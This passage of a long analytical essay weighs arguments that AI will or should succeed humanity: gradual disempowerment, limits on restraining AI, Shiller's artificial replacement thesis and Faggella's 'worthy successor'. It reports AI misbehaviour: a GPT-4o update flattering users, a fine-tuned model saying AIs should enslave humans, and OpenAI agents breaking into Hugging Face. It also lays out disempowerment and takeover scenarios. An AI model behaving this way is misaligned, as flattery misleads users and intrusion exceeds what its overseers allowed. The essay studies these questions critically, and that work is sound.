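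Adding premises also makes the conclusion less certain. Someone who gave each of Sutton's four steps a 90% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were, would put the chance that all four are true at about 66%. That is high enough to be alarming, but it leaves about a one-in-three chance that at least one step is false.

### Losing power without a takeover

An AI could also gain power without wanting it, because people handed it over. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues, gives the fullest account of how this might happen. It argues that companies, governments and voters have reason to hand over power, whether or not AIs want it.

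Societies look after people partly because they need them. Companies, for example, pay workers because they need the work. Once AI does that work better and for less, companies replace their workers, and later the managers who decide what to buy and build. People then lose their wages and most of their say over what the economy produces.

Culture has always depended on people to make its stories and pass on its norms. Customs that left people unable to work or feed themselves tended to die out along with their followers. If AI does the work and produces most of what people watch and read, a culture that is bad for humans can keep spreading. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of notes critical of the paper overall, calls this one of the paper's best points.

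Governments need people too, as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and this gives them a reason to keep people reasonably content. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies and uses AI for policing has less reason to do so. Some states that get most of their revenue from oil already tax their citizens very little and give them very little say in how they are governed.

Losses in one of these areas speed up losses in the others. Companies that grow rich from AI can lobby for laws that favor it. A government that no longer depends on taxes from wages has less reason to protect jobs, so more people lose them. People without incomes can't pay for newspapers or political parties of their own, and a culture full of AI-generated persuasion makes it harder for them to organize. This can happen without anyone wanting it, because a manager who replaces a department with AI is only trying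 to keep up with a competitor who did the same.

Kulveit and his colleagues expect the resulting loss of power to be global and permanent, and think it could end in human extinction. Permanence is a demanding condition. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that humans routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the rules or take the authority back. It counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way of ever regaining it. A country could therefore run almost entirely on AI without having been through a succession, if its citizens could still change how it was run. A country could also keep its parliament and elections long after they had stopped having any effect.

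### Would every human lose power?

The main objection is that some people would keep their power. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that people who lose their wages would still own companies, land and machines. If AIs earn nothing, all income goes to the owners. If AIs do earn wages, those wages may fall to subsistence, and governments could tax whatever was left. The notes therefore predict that wealth will become extremely concentrated among humans, but not that humans as a whole will lose it.

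The notes make a similar point about politics. A few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the governments of the leading countries. If their AI systems are honest and do what they ask, the systems will warn them when they are about to lose control. According to the notes, there is no apparent reason why these people would keep competing until none of them had any power left. The notes' guess is that every human losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

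Defenders of the paper answer with an imaginary contest between two groups, each made up of humans and AIs. The first group tells its AIs to make it as powerful as possible. The second does the same, but adds that its humans must stay in charge. This constraint puts the second group at a disadvantage, so the first group wins, and the winning group's humans may well have lost control by then. Critics question the assumption that only one group can win. If both can survive, the second may end up poorer but still in control of itself.

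If forty billionaires ran the world, it would be terrible for almost everyone else, but AI would not have succeeded humanity. The default-trajectory argument depends on the stronger claim that no humans will be in charge, and there is less reason to believe this if AI does what its owners want.

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* does describe one path to the stronger outcome that its author finds more convincing than expected. The scenario has about twenty leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries, and hundreds of smaller firms adapting AI for customers. The AIs don't seek power, but they have some aims of their own that nobody has fully removed. People who let them pursue those aims get ahead of people who don't, and cautious investors keep a shrinking share. Those who get ahead gradually come to think this is fine, and that it isn't their place to judge an AI that wants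 to spend its resources on paperclips. Their belief in succession then helps bring it about.

A second objection is that in a gradual process, people would see the problem develop and have time to fix it with the help of capable AI. However, *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes a scenario in which, by the time the pattern is obvious, automated systems run so much of the economy that shutting them down would cause an immediate collapse.

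A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* says that corrigible AI, which lets people correct it or switch it off, would solve exactly this problem. It would at least keep disempowerment reversible. But people would still have to want to reverse it, and a company that switched off its AI while its rivals kept theirs running might not last long.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on how the law should treat AI agents, relies on politics instead. It says that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and his colleagues worry that even if people keep the vote, governments will no longer need to take notice of it. So the vote is most useful early, while governments still depend on people's work.

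In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that the people in these scenarios are too passive. He says Kulveit and his colleagues include feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would slow things down, such as strikes, new parties and revolts. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, the Writers Guild of America went on strike and won rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that the workers AI threatens are often highly skilled and may organize better than earlier victims of automation. He also expects the United States, China and the European Union to follow different paths, because their laws and institutions differ so much.

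He is right that people are unlikely to lose power smoothly. But the machine-breakers lost, and he acknowledges that the direct impact of such revolts was short-lived. Future revolts might fail more easily, since a government with AI police would not have to worry about its soldiers changing sides. Resistance makes the future harder to predict, which counts against calling succession inevitable, but workers have rarely kept a profitable machine out permanently.

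### Technologies that people held back

Governments and scientists have a better record. Hanson complained in 2023 that the public had in effect voted against nuclear energy about fifty years earlier and, more recently, against genetic engineering of humans. He considers this a warning that frightened voters can hold back progress. But if he is right about these cases, people can sometimes refuse a powerful technology.

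Nuclear energy is the weaker example. People slowed it down in many places without stopping it. Nuclear plants supplied about 17% of the world's electricity in the mid-1990s and supply about 9% now. Fear of accidents contributed to the decline, but so did construction costs, and countries that turned away from nuclear power could burn coal and gas instead. France went ahead and still gets about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors.

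Countries have come closer to really refusing human genetic engineering. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls before birth. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Nobody has since built an industry on his work. But a country that doesn't edit human embryos gives its military and commercial rivals very little advantage in the short run, because an edited child takes about twenty years to grow up. Superintelligence, by contrast, could bring an advantage within months.

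The spread of nuclear weapons is a harder test, because the bomb gives a country an obvious advantage. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that between 15 and 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. More than sixty years later, nine do. Alliances and treaties helped, but so did the difficulty of making the enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. Inspectors can also look for the plants that make them. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous biological weapons program after signing it.

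Advanced AI currently resembles nuclear weapons in ways that make it easier to restrict. Training the largest models takes huge numbers of specialized chips, which only a few companies can make, and data centers that use as much power as a city. Inspectors could find these. But people can copy a finished AI in minutes, and researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. A limit on big data centers might work for some years and then gradually stop working.

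Governments could not stop gradual disempowerment by inspecting a few dozen data centers, because it would happen through millions of managers, officials and customers choosing AI over people, often using AI that is already on sale. A government would need taxes, labor laws, or rules about which decisions a human has to make, and it would need to keep them in place while other countries got richer without them.

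Jedlička borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. People choose once when they invent something and again when they adopt it. This is a fair description of a single country with time to think, but refusing a technology is much harder when a rival's military already uses it.

### Slower and never

In 2026, AI companies showed that they could slow down, at least briefly. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for external evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*.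 Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing.

But President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". That month the United States and China agreed to hold talks about AI and set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents, but neither promised to build AI more slowly.

These pauses are evidence against the strongest form of Moravec's claim, since two companies in fierce competition stopped some of their work and neither collapsed. But each pause covered only part of the company's work, lasted weeks, and was meant to be temporary, so we can infer very little from them about whether the world could stop for a century.

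People who call succession inevitable usually mean that it will happen sooner or later, so delaying it doesn't seem to refute their claim. If there were a 5% chance of succession every year, humans would have less than a 1% chance of staying in charge for a century. Cutting the yearly chance to 0.5% would raise that to about 61%. In both cases, succession would eventually become almost certain.

But this is only because the yearly chance stays the same. If the chance were 5% in the first decade and halved in every decade after that, the chance that succession *ever* happens would be only about 10%. So "sooner or later" doesn't follow just because nobody can rule succession out in any particular year. It depends on whether the danger shrinks as people learn to manage it. Better inspections and more trustworthy AI would reduce the danger, while cheaper computing would increase it. Sutton takes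 for granted that it won't shrink fast enough when he uses the words "eventually" and "over time".

Delaying succession would matter to people alive now, even if succession still happened eventually. If succession came fifty years later, most of today's adults could live out their lives in a world that humans still ran. But a laboratory acting alone may be able to delay it by only a few months if its competitors are close behind.

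### Why people believe it

Ruxandra Teslo wrote *Handing over humanity* three weeks after moving to San Francisco, where she found that many people had already concluded that succession could not be prevented. One AI builder told her that nobody could stop superintelligence. Teslo writes that the builder sounded resigned, as though someone elsewhere had made the decision.

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit suggests how such beliefs spread. Most people who build AI have heard the arguments that it could be catastrophic and keep building it, which is uncomfortable because almost everyone wants to see themselves as good. It is also sad to imagine becoming obsolete, frightening to think about extinction, and unpleasant to be on the losing side. And people have learned from the last few centuries that technology usually makes life better, which conflicts with the idea that the next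 technology might kill them.

Kulveit suggests that people relieve the tension by combining old ideas until they find a mixture that makes the builder a hero, puts him on the right side of history and promises a good future. Believing that succession is inevitable helps, because a person who thinks it will come anyway doesn't have to feel like the cause of it. Kulveit's example is a claim by Matthew Barnett and two coauthors that the only real choice is whether to hasten the revolution ourselves or wait for others to start it.

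Kulveit thinks successionist ideologies are false and dangerous, but he says he is setting aside whether they are true. One commenter objects that it is bad form to psychologize opponents before answering their arguments, and adds that someone could write much the same essay about people who worry about AI safety. Kulveit partly agrees, and says he has similar concerns about how beliefs in AI doom spread.

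The commenter has a point, because a belief can be true even if someone holds it for emotional reasons. A passenger who believes his plane will land safely because he can't bear to think otherwise will almost certainly be right. To find out whether succession is inevitable, we have to examine Sutton's steps and the evidence about competition and restraint. Kulveit's account doesn't help with that.

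Why AI builders believe that nobody can stop superintelligence affects how much weight to give their opinions. If a hundred engineers had each studied the matter and reached that conclusion, their agreement would be good evidence, but if they believe it mainly because it makes their jobs easier to live with, a hundred of them are hardly more convincing than one. Teslo says that being close to a technology doesn't make people much better at predicting its effects on society, though she still thinks the rest of us should take the builders seriously. Nobody has measured how many builders came to the belief in each of these ways.

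Believing that succession cannot be prevented can also help bring it about. Jedlička gives the example of a bank run, which the sociologist Robert Merton made famous. If enough customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, a laboratory has little reason to hold back if it expects its rivals to build superintelligence anyway, and the rivals reason the same way about the laboratory. Jedlička thinks the expectation could also have the opposite effect, because people who become convinced that AI is about to replace them may organize against it well before it can.

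## A designed successor would live better than humans do

Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that if people can create beings whose lives are much better than ours, humans should arrange their own extinction so that such beings can have the planet. This argument doesn't rely on any forecast about competition or value drift. If designed successors would be better than both a human future and anything that might replace us by default, creating them would be an improvement however likely default succession was.

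### What Shiller assumes

Shiller assumes that people will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way. These minds could fall in love, feel joy, write novels full of self-doubt and appreciate the beauty of a theorem. In 2017 he thought it reasonable to guess that AI would match or surpass humans in every kind of thinking by the end of the century.

Shiller recognizes that the main doubt will be whether such minds could be conscious. He replies that engineers already copy the main functions of neurons, with increasingly impressive results. If neurons control everything we do, and artificial parts can do what neurons do, then the right arrangement of artificial parts would act just as we do. We think other animals have experiences because they behave somewhat like us as a result of similar processes in their heads, and Shiller expects we would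 feel considerable pressure to say the same about machines.

Behavior is weaker evidence of feelings in a chatbot than in a dog, because a system that learned from human writing would talk about feelings whether or not it had any. In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) combined several leading theories of consciousness in one probabilistic model to assess the evidence. They found that the evidence was against the language models of 2024 being conscious, but not decisively, and that the evidence against simpler AI systems being conscious was much stronger.

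There might be little point in creating successors that weren't conscious. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024), a commentary on a proposal to prepare artificial successors in case humans die out, asks how many of us would want extra years of life as a sleepwalker. We might become brilliant at chess or finish a great novel, but we would never be aware of it. Machines that kept advancing science with nobody aware of the results would be in a similar position.

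Someone who judges only by expected value might still favor replacing humans with successors that probably wouldn't be conscious. If conscious successors would have a hundred times as much total well-being as humans, replacement would have the higher expected value whenever the chance of their being conscious was above 1%. At a chance just above 1%, the most likely result by far would be a planet without any experiences. Shiller doesn't propose this, because his conclusion applies only once people really can make creatures with better lives. But people would have to decide whether they could, and they could be wrong.

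Shiller also assumes that designers could fairly easily leave out human vices. Evolution shaped our bodies and minds for survival, not for well-being. We age, lose our mobility and sharpness, get sick and die. We also want things we can't have, give in to temptations we later regret, and treat each other cruelly for arbitrary reasons. Shiller thinks an intelligent being need not have any of these problems, and that our creations could be wise, loyal, good-humored and permanently healthy.

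### From avoiding harm to doing good

Most people accept that it would be wrong to make ourselves a little better off by doing far greater harm to future generations, even if our choice also changed who was born. Shiller starts from this idea, which he calls the Future Nonmaleficence Principle. For example, it would be wrong to keep heating the climate for profit, even though many of the people who suffered from it would never have existed otherwise.

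He argues that anyone who accepts it should also accept the Future Beneficence Principle. Under this principle, we should make life much better for future generations whenever we would have to sacrifice comparatively little, even if different people will exist as a result.

One of his reasons is that it's hard to separate improving future lives from not making them worse. A doctor can harm a patient or merely decline to help her, because the patient already has some level of health. But people who don't exist yet have no level of well-being to start from, and each option may bring different people into existence. Shiller says that a rule against lowering their well-being can therefore only be a rule against choosing the option with less of it. He sees no reason why such a rule wouldn't also require us to choose the option with more. (He considers and rejects the idea that doing harm is worse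 than allowing it.)

His other reason is that most policies with large effects on the far future do both good and harm. If we had to count the harms and ignore the benefits, we could hardly adopt any of them, even those that did far more good than harm.

The second reason supports less than Shiller needs, because even if benefits counted half as much as harms, people could still adopt a policy whose benefits were three times its harms. The first reason is better, but people can resist it if they think we owe future generations good lives rather than the best possible ones. On that view, causing climate change may still be wrong because it could push lives below an acceptable standard, but people whose descendants would live well have no duty to replace them with someone happier.

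Shiller compares his principle with Procreative Beneficence, the bioethicist Julian Savulescu's 2001 proposal that parents should select, from the children they could have, the one who can expect the best life. Savulescu was writing about medical choices in ordinary human reproduction. Shiller extends the idea to "artificial progeny" and says that it does not matter morally whether a child is made of silicon. He prefers his own principle because it counts every later generation as well as the next one. If people could start a permanent utopia, its benefits would keep adding up.

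Jon Rueda points out in *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity* (2022) that Savulescu's principle applies only to people who are going to have a child anyway, and gives nobody a reason to have one. A couple who didn't regard an artificial creature as their child could accept the principle and still ignore Shiller's extension of it.

### Extinction without force

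Shiller argues that human lives are far from the best possible, and that the limited land, energy and materials that support them could support more well-being in artificial creatures. So once people can design creatures that live significantly better than humans and use resources more efficiently, he says, we should "engineer the extinction of the human race" and give the resources to them. He calls this the Artificial Replacement Thesis.

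Under Shiller's proposal, humans would have artificial children instead of natural ones, or each generation would be much smaller than the last. If every couple had one child, for example, 8 billion people would have only about 8 million descendants in the tenth generation, roughly 300 years later. Shiller rules out forcing extinction on people, and he isn't asking anyone to commit suicide. He also thinks the last humans need not be lonely, because they would have each other and their artificial children for company.

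He also leaves open how strong the reason for replacement is. He allows that we may do nothing wrong if we don't replace ourselves, and that a right to reproductive freedom may entitle anyone to have natural children. He claims only that replacing ourselves is "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species".

These limits make the extinction he wants very unlikely. If people are allowed to have natural children, some will, and one group with large families, such as the Amish, would be enough to keep humanity going.

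Shiller's conditions also rule out most of what a laboratory might do. A laboratory that built successors to take over while most people objected would be forcing replacement on them. Under the conditions, it could at most offer people the choice.

Philosophers disagree about whether such a peaceful extinction would be bad. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Torres holds, with some qualifications, that extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths on the way there. On this view, if everyone freely chose to have no children, the species' disappearance would not be bad. Others think the loss of everything that would have followed is bad in itself. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to reproduce "the greatest of conceivable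 crimes".

Shiller's proposal addresses both sides' concerns. Nobody would die early, and there would still be happy lives in the future, though not human ones. But Torres's view only removes an objection to extinction, without giving anyone a reason to bring it about.

Some people would not call Shiller's proposal human extinction. Torres notes that the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" to include any descendants with at least our moral status, even nonbiological ones. People who agree that we must prevent human extinction may therefore disagree about whether to prevent what Shiller proposes.

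### Flaws, cures and variety

One of three objections Shiller answers is that human imperfections make our lives better, because there is little satisfaction in achieving something that was never difficult. Shiller agrees that obstacles can improve a life, but he thinks it would be an extraordinary coincidence if we already had the right number of them. Parents don't teach their children to be bad with money so that the children will enjoy financial security more later. If some flaws do make life better, designers could include them, even insecurities that make a creature keep failing at love.

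This answer would require designers to know which flaws improve a life and how to produce them. Philosophers haven't agreed on which flaws improve human lives, and the question could be harder for minds unlike ours.

Another objection is that medicine could improve humans, so nobody needs to replace them. Shiller replies that it is probably easier to build a good design from scratch than to repair a body that evolution didn't make easy to fix. Genes and environment interact in complicated ways, so removing one flaw may cause a bigger problem elsewhere. But Shiller also assumes that people can make minds with more insight than any human, and those minds could presumably help cure aging and depression. Humans would have to wait a long time for such cures, but Shiller's successors might also have to wait centuries for humans to die out.

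His second reply is that even perfect humans would need a lot of food and space. Artificial creatures might need much less, so the same resources would support more of them. This is a reason to have fewer humans only while the two groups compete for the same resources. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so if artificial creatures could live in space, they could leave the whole planet to us and give up almost nothing.

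The last objection is that humans add variety to the world, as gorillas and blue whales do. Shiller answers that designers could create far more variety than exists among humans, who are rather alike. He adds that humans have done enormous damage to nature's variety, and that it may be unfair to create beings with worse lives just to make the world more interesting. If the species still seems worth keeping, a small number of people could live on in a few communities.

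This is a bigger concession than Shiller suggests. If some humans can stay, the question becomes how many, and his argument no longer requires extinction.

Shiller accepts that readers may find his conclusion unacceptable and reject one of his assumptions because of it. He suggests that they could deny that people can create artificial minds or know that they have done so, claim that human value is irreplaceable, or claim that we owe future generations very little. He calls doubt about artificial minds very reasonable, but warns that anyone who relies on it may have to think again as people learn more about consciousness.

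### Would an unplanned successor do as well?

Shiller thinks the successors he proposes would live well because somebody would design them to. Matthew Barnett argues in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024) that even AIs that took over by accident might make the future about as valuable as humans would.

Barnett is addressing total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of well-being and don't mind who has it. For them, an AI takeover differs from an asteroid that kills everyone, because the AIs could go on to build a civilization. If the AIs are conscious and get what they want, it doesn't matter to them that the AIs want different things from us. He says that a person's desire for a luxury watch isn't obviously worthier than an AI's desire for a paperclip, since fulfilling either could bring conscious satisfaction.

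People who expect an accidental AI future to be worthless often assume that the AIs wouldn't be conscious. Barnett replies that consciousness seems to have evolved separately in octopuses and humans, whose last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm, so it is probably not rare. Most theories also hold that consciousness depends on how a mind processes information, not on what the mind is made of.

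A better argument for human control is that some humans want to fill the universe with happy lives, and AIs that shared human preferences would help them. Barnett thinks this argument is weak because very few humans want this. Most would rather preserve wild nature than build data centers full of happy minds there, and people usually create other conscious creatures to eat them. AIs that learned from human writing would share many of our moral concepts and might be no worse than humans by utilitarian standards. So he thinks aligning AI with human preferences could be roughly neutral for a total utilitarian. He still supports it because people alive today would die in a violent takeover.

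A commenter replied that utilitarians should support alignment anyway, because humans could still hand over the universe later if AIs turn out to deserve it. Barnett answered that this helps only if humans would make good choices, and that delay harms people who are dying now. But a takeover is much harder to reverse than a delay, which gives a utilitarian a reason to wait even if humans are only moderately likely to choose well.

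Another commenter pointed out that AIs might spend most of their time working rather than enjoying the results. Pain might not be useful to a clever mind, but fear and stress could be. If so, an accidental civilization of AIs could be full of suffering. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* gives a simpler reason to doubt that a rogue AI would make a good successor, which is that its makers would have designed it purely as a tool.

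If Barnett is right, we have less reason both to fear accidental successors and to design better ones. Suppose a human future is worth 100 points and a carefully designed successor is worth 150. If an accidental successor is worth 20, careful design gains 130 points, but if it is worth 100, the gain is only 50. The gain may be close to zero if almost any sophisticated mind would find satisfaction in its own way.

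Careful design could still be worthwhile. Barnett compares AIs that share human preferences with AIs that don't, while Shiller wants AIs whose own lives go well. An AI could serve humans faithfully and still be miserable. Barnett's conclusion also rests largely on uncertainty in both directions. A future that might be either wonderful or terrible can have the same average value as a human one, but a designer who could rule out the terrible versions would raise that average.

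But companies don't currently build AIs to be happy. Barnett expects that, if humans solve alignment, they will mostly spend their resources on their own consumption. Companies would then create conscious AIs only if those did the work more cheaply than unconscious ones. Shiller's argument doesn't support building such AIs on purpose.

### The cost of getting there

Rueda examines a similar duty for transformation through genetic engineering instead of AI. He imagines people changing human genes over many generations until their descendants could no longer have children with ordinary humans. Under what he calls the Principle of the Best Interests of Posthumanity, we have a moral duty to direct human enhancement toward an existence substantially more valuable than ours.

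Rueda asks whether humans would have a duty to make themselves extinct if posthumans would live better lives. He thinks they would on a strict utilitarian view, which counts everyone's well-being equally whatever their species. If posthumans were twice as happy as we are, a world of 5 billion posthumans would contain more happiness than a world of 8 billion humans. Extinction would then be an ordinary duty rather than an act of exceptional generosity. Preference utilitarians could reply that posthumans don't exist yet and so have no preferences to satisfy. But classical utilitarians, who want to maximize happiness, would count the happiness posthumans could have.

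In the end Rueda rejects the principle, for three reasons.

1. The whole of humanity would have to take part, and many people would refuse. Humans and posthumans would probably live side by side for a long time, perhaps with one group dominating the other.
2. The generations in between would pay for benefits that might never arrive. They would spend money on enhancement that could have gone to poverty or climate change, and an asteroid or a nuclear war could then end the project halfway.
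3. We don't know what posthumans would value. We may be no better able to imagine their idea of a good life than a chimpanzee is to imagine ours.

The first objection also applies to Shiller, and his ban on force makes cooperation even harder. The second is less of a problem for him because his principle applies only when we would lose comparatively little. But even then, replacing us would be a mistake if the successors died out soon after the last humans. A careful version of his plan would keep enough humans around to start again, at least for a few centuries.

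The third objection looks different for designed minds, because designers might choose what their creations value and could then make sure that those creatures enjoyed their lives. But the designers would be relying on human ideas of a good life, and a creature that loves whatever life it gets isn't necessarily living well. For example, we wouldn't think much better of factory farming if breeders produced chickens that loved their cages.

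Rueda adds that posthumans might be dissatisfied with their own well-being and want to replace themselves with something better. Shiller's principle would give them a reason to do so. Each group of successors would have to make way for the next until one reached the best possible life, if there is such a thing.

In *Do we have Procreative Obligations to AI Superbeneficiaries?* (2023), Sherri Conklin argues against creating AI superbeneficiaries for their own benefit. A superbeneficiary, a term from Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, is a being whose interests matter more than a human's because it has more of them or more valuable ones. An AI might feel much more intense pleasure than we can, experience more of it per hour because it thinks faster, and copy itself as long as there are computers to run the copies. Some utilitarian views would then imply that we ought to create as many such AIs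 as possible. Conklin thinks a Kantian, who cares about rational beings once they exist, would probably see no such duty.

Conklin rejects the duty by borrowing from antinatalism, the view that having children is wrong. She prefers a version that accepts that human life is valuable and asks people to have fewer children for a while so that climate change doesn't destroy humanity. She relies on this version rather than the pessimistic ones, which hold that life is too painful or humans too wicked. She argues that the same reasoning applies to AIs, which use a lot of energy and need hardware that contains scarce metals and wears out quickly. A growing population of them would use up what it needed to survive and worsen climate disasters such as floods and fires, which can destroy data centers as well as people.

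Shiller expects artificial creatures to use resources much more efficiently than humans, a factual claim that Conklin disputes. An Nvidia H100 chip, which many AI companies use, draws up to 700 watts, while humanity's total energy use comes to about 2,400 watts per person. A mind that ran on one chip would therefore use less energy than a person, but a mind that needed a hundred would use far more. Nobody knows how many chips a mind with a rich inner life would need.

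Even if Conklin is right about today's technology, her argument supports waiting until AIs can live sustainably, and she allows that the obligation may be temporary. Her argument would be much weaker if people learned to recycle the metals and power the machines cleanly.

### If the vices are hard to leave out

Shiller lists the places where skeptics might disagree with him, but he doesn't mention his assumption that designers could easily leave out human vices. He may have been too confident in that assumption.

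Developers train today's AI on vast amounts of human writing and then adjust it by rewarding the answers they prefer, so they don't choose its traits one by one. Barnett counts on this writing to give AIs something like our moral concepts, but it also contains a lot of vanity, cruelty and prejudice.

Rewards can also introduce vices. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company had trained it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often like flattery. Shiller blames human flaws on evolution favoring survival over well-being. Training on ratings similarly favors what pleases raters over the AI's well-being.

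A change to one trait can also affect others. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with security holes and not tell the user about them. When they asked it about unrelated subjects, it sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. The same code had no such effect when the users in the training examples requested insecure code for a computer security class. So a model's character can depend on details of its training that a designer might easily overlook.

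Researchers at OpenAI found later that year that a few hundred examples of good behavior could largely undo this kind of damage, so developers can correct some vices once they notice them. But OpenAI also made the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so it still couldn't reliably keep bad behavior out of its most capable systems.

These cases concern how AIs behave, while Shiller's argument is about how well they live. A selfish creature may be happy, although it will probably make others less happy. A company could also train an AI to say that it loves its life, in which case its saying so would be no evidence that it does. The methods that might remove an AI's vices could make it harder to find out whether removing them had improved its life.

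Part of Shiller's argument would hold even if the psychological vices were hard to remove. An artificial creature that ran as software wouldn't get arthritis, and it might never lose its parents or its memory. For many people, a life with ordinary human faults but without aging would still be a great improvement. But death also ends the rule of tyrants, and a population of immortals with our appetite for power might be worse off than we are.

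Mistakes would also spread further, because a designer who overlooked a bad temper could pass it on to a billion copies, while human parents who pass on the same flaw affect one family. Shiller's thesis applies only when successors would live significantly better than humans, so people would need to watch artificial communities for a long time before having fewer children themselves. Until then, his argument supports only further study.

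If keeping vices out of an AI takes great care, successors that arise by default will probably have more vices than designed ones. Greater difficulty in keeping vices out therefore weakens Shiller's case for replacing humans, but it strengthens the case for designing a successor if humans are going to be replaced anyway.

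## If some handover is coming, choose the successor

Someone who thinks succession would be a terrible loss can still care about what succeeds us. If humans are going to hand over the future whatever anyone does, it seems better to choose who gets it than to leave that to whichever companies sell the most AI. This is easier to defend than Derek Shiller's position, because its supporters only have to show that a designed successor would be better than an accidental one, not that it would be better than a human future. They can rely on people like Richard Sutton for the claim that some handover is coming.

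In practice, the best-known people who argue this way also like the idea of a successor more than the argument requires.

### The worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, wants developers to aim for what he calls a worthy successor, an intelligence so wise and powerful that you would gladly let it, instead of humanity, decide where life goes next. His podcast, The Trajectory, has a series of at least thirty interviews about intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity".

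Faggella believes no species lasts. Humans will eventually turn into something else or die out, so in his view an "eternal hominid kingdom" is impossible. At a symposium in 2025, he compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that happens to carry it. He said the flame may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He suggested that we should let AI carry it if AI could take it much further than we can and have experiences better than any we can imagine.

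He also uses the word "potentia", which he takes from the seventeenth-century philosopher Baruch Spinoza, who thought that everything strives to go on existing. Potentia is the power by which it does so. Faggella applies the word to all the abilities that help living things survive, such as shells, wings, memory, language and science. Life has gained more of these abilities over billions of years, and some of them made new kinds of value possible. A bacterium can swim toward food, but it can't enjoy music. Faggella expects there are kinds of value as far beyond us as music is beyond bacteria.

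So he thinks a worthy successor has to be conscious, because otherwise the flame goes out, and has to be able to keep developing new powers by itself. He discussed kinds of succession to avoid when the journalist Robert Wright interviewed him in *AI After Us* (2026).

The human form presumably can't last forever, but that is no reason to replace it soon. A typical mammal species survives roughly a million years, and ours is about 300,000 years old. If we are typical, we could last another 700,000 years and spend a few thousand of them learning how to build something better.

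Faggella's two tests also leave out how a successor would treat others. A conscious AI that exterminated every other form of life might be excellent at surviving and developing new abilities. His definition seems to exclude it, since few of us would gladly let it take over. But people would disagree about which successors they would gladly accept, and somebody would have to decide whose preferences counted.

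Joe Carlsmith gave Faggella another answer in the interview *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the “Successor”*. As the title suggests, he thinks the successor to aim for is our own civilization, made wiser with the help of AI. That civilization could decide later whether to hand anything over, and would be better at deciding than we are.

### Dissent at the symposium

Faggella made his comparison with the flame at an invitation-only meeting at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended and describes the meeting in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Guests came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that influence American AI policy, but Samuel could name only the keynote speakers. She concludes that successionism is becoming highly influential. However, people also go to meetings out of curiosity,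 and one guest clearly hadn't come because he agreed.

Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said that AI could just be a tool that helps humans flourish. Faggella told him that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. Carson was rejecting the premise that a handover is coming, since nobody has to choose a successor if AI can remain a tool.

The other guests didn't all want the same thing either. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist told Samuel that AI should work out how best to merge with humans, and that people should then take it "off the leash" and let it direct its own evolution and ours. The biologist expected only a select group of people to survive. A researcher from a major AI company was content for no humans to survive. He said developers had trained AI on human writing, so the human spirit would in some sense live on.

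The researcher's standard is too low to give anyone a reason to choose carefully. Almost any language model learns from human writing, including one that feels nothing or one that would torture its subjects. Many successors that would satisfy this researcher would fail Faggella's tests of worthiness.

Samuel agrees with the successionists that we can't expect humans to look the same in a thousand or a million years. But she objects to calling another species more valuable than ours, because she thinks value is always value *to* someone, and humans are valuable to humans. This is a good argument against the idea that the universe itself prefers intelligent machines, but a weaker one against conscious successors, whose lives could be valuable to them. Still, people alive now would miss out if they were replaced, while successors who are never created don't miss anything.

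### Merging with the machines

Some of the guests were transhumanists, who want to transform humanity rather than replace it. Sam Altman also preferred transformation in his 2017 blog post about whether humans would merge with machines or fade out. He expected conflict between two species that both wanted to dominate the planet, and he thought a merge was probably the best case because it would put everyone on one team. He used "merge" loosely, to include both electrodes in the brain and a very close friendship with a chatbot.

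A friendship with a chatbot wouldn't do much to keep humans in charge, since a powerful AI could be friendly to people whose opinions no longer mattered. To protect humans, a merge would have to make them part of whatever held power.

Scott Alexander thinks this won't happen by default. In *Should The Future Be Human?* he points out that people have never merged with their tools. Surgeons could implant guns in people's arms, but it would be a terrible idea. He adds that a brain implant that did sums would be hardly better than a handheld calculator. Merging with an AI in any deeper sense would require surgeons to rewire every part of the brain, until it was unclear whether it was still your brain. By the time anyone could do that, the human would add nothing, as in his chess example.

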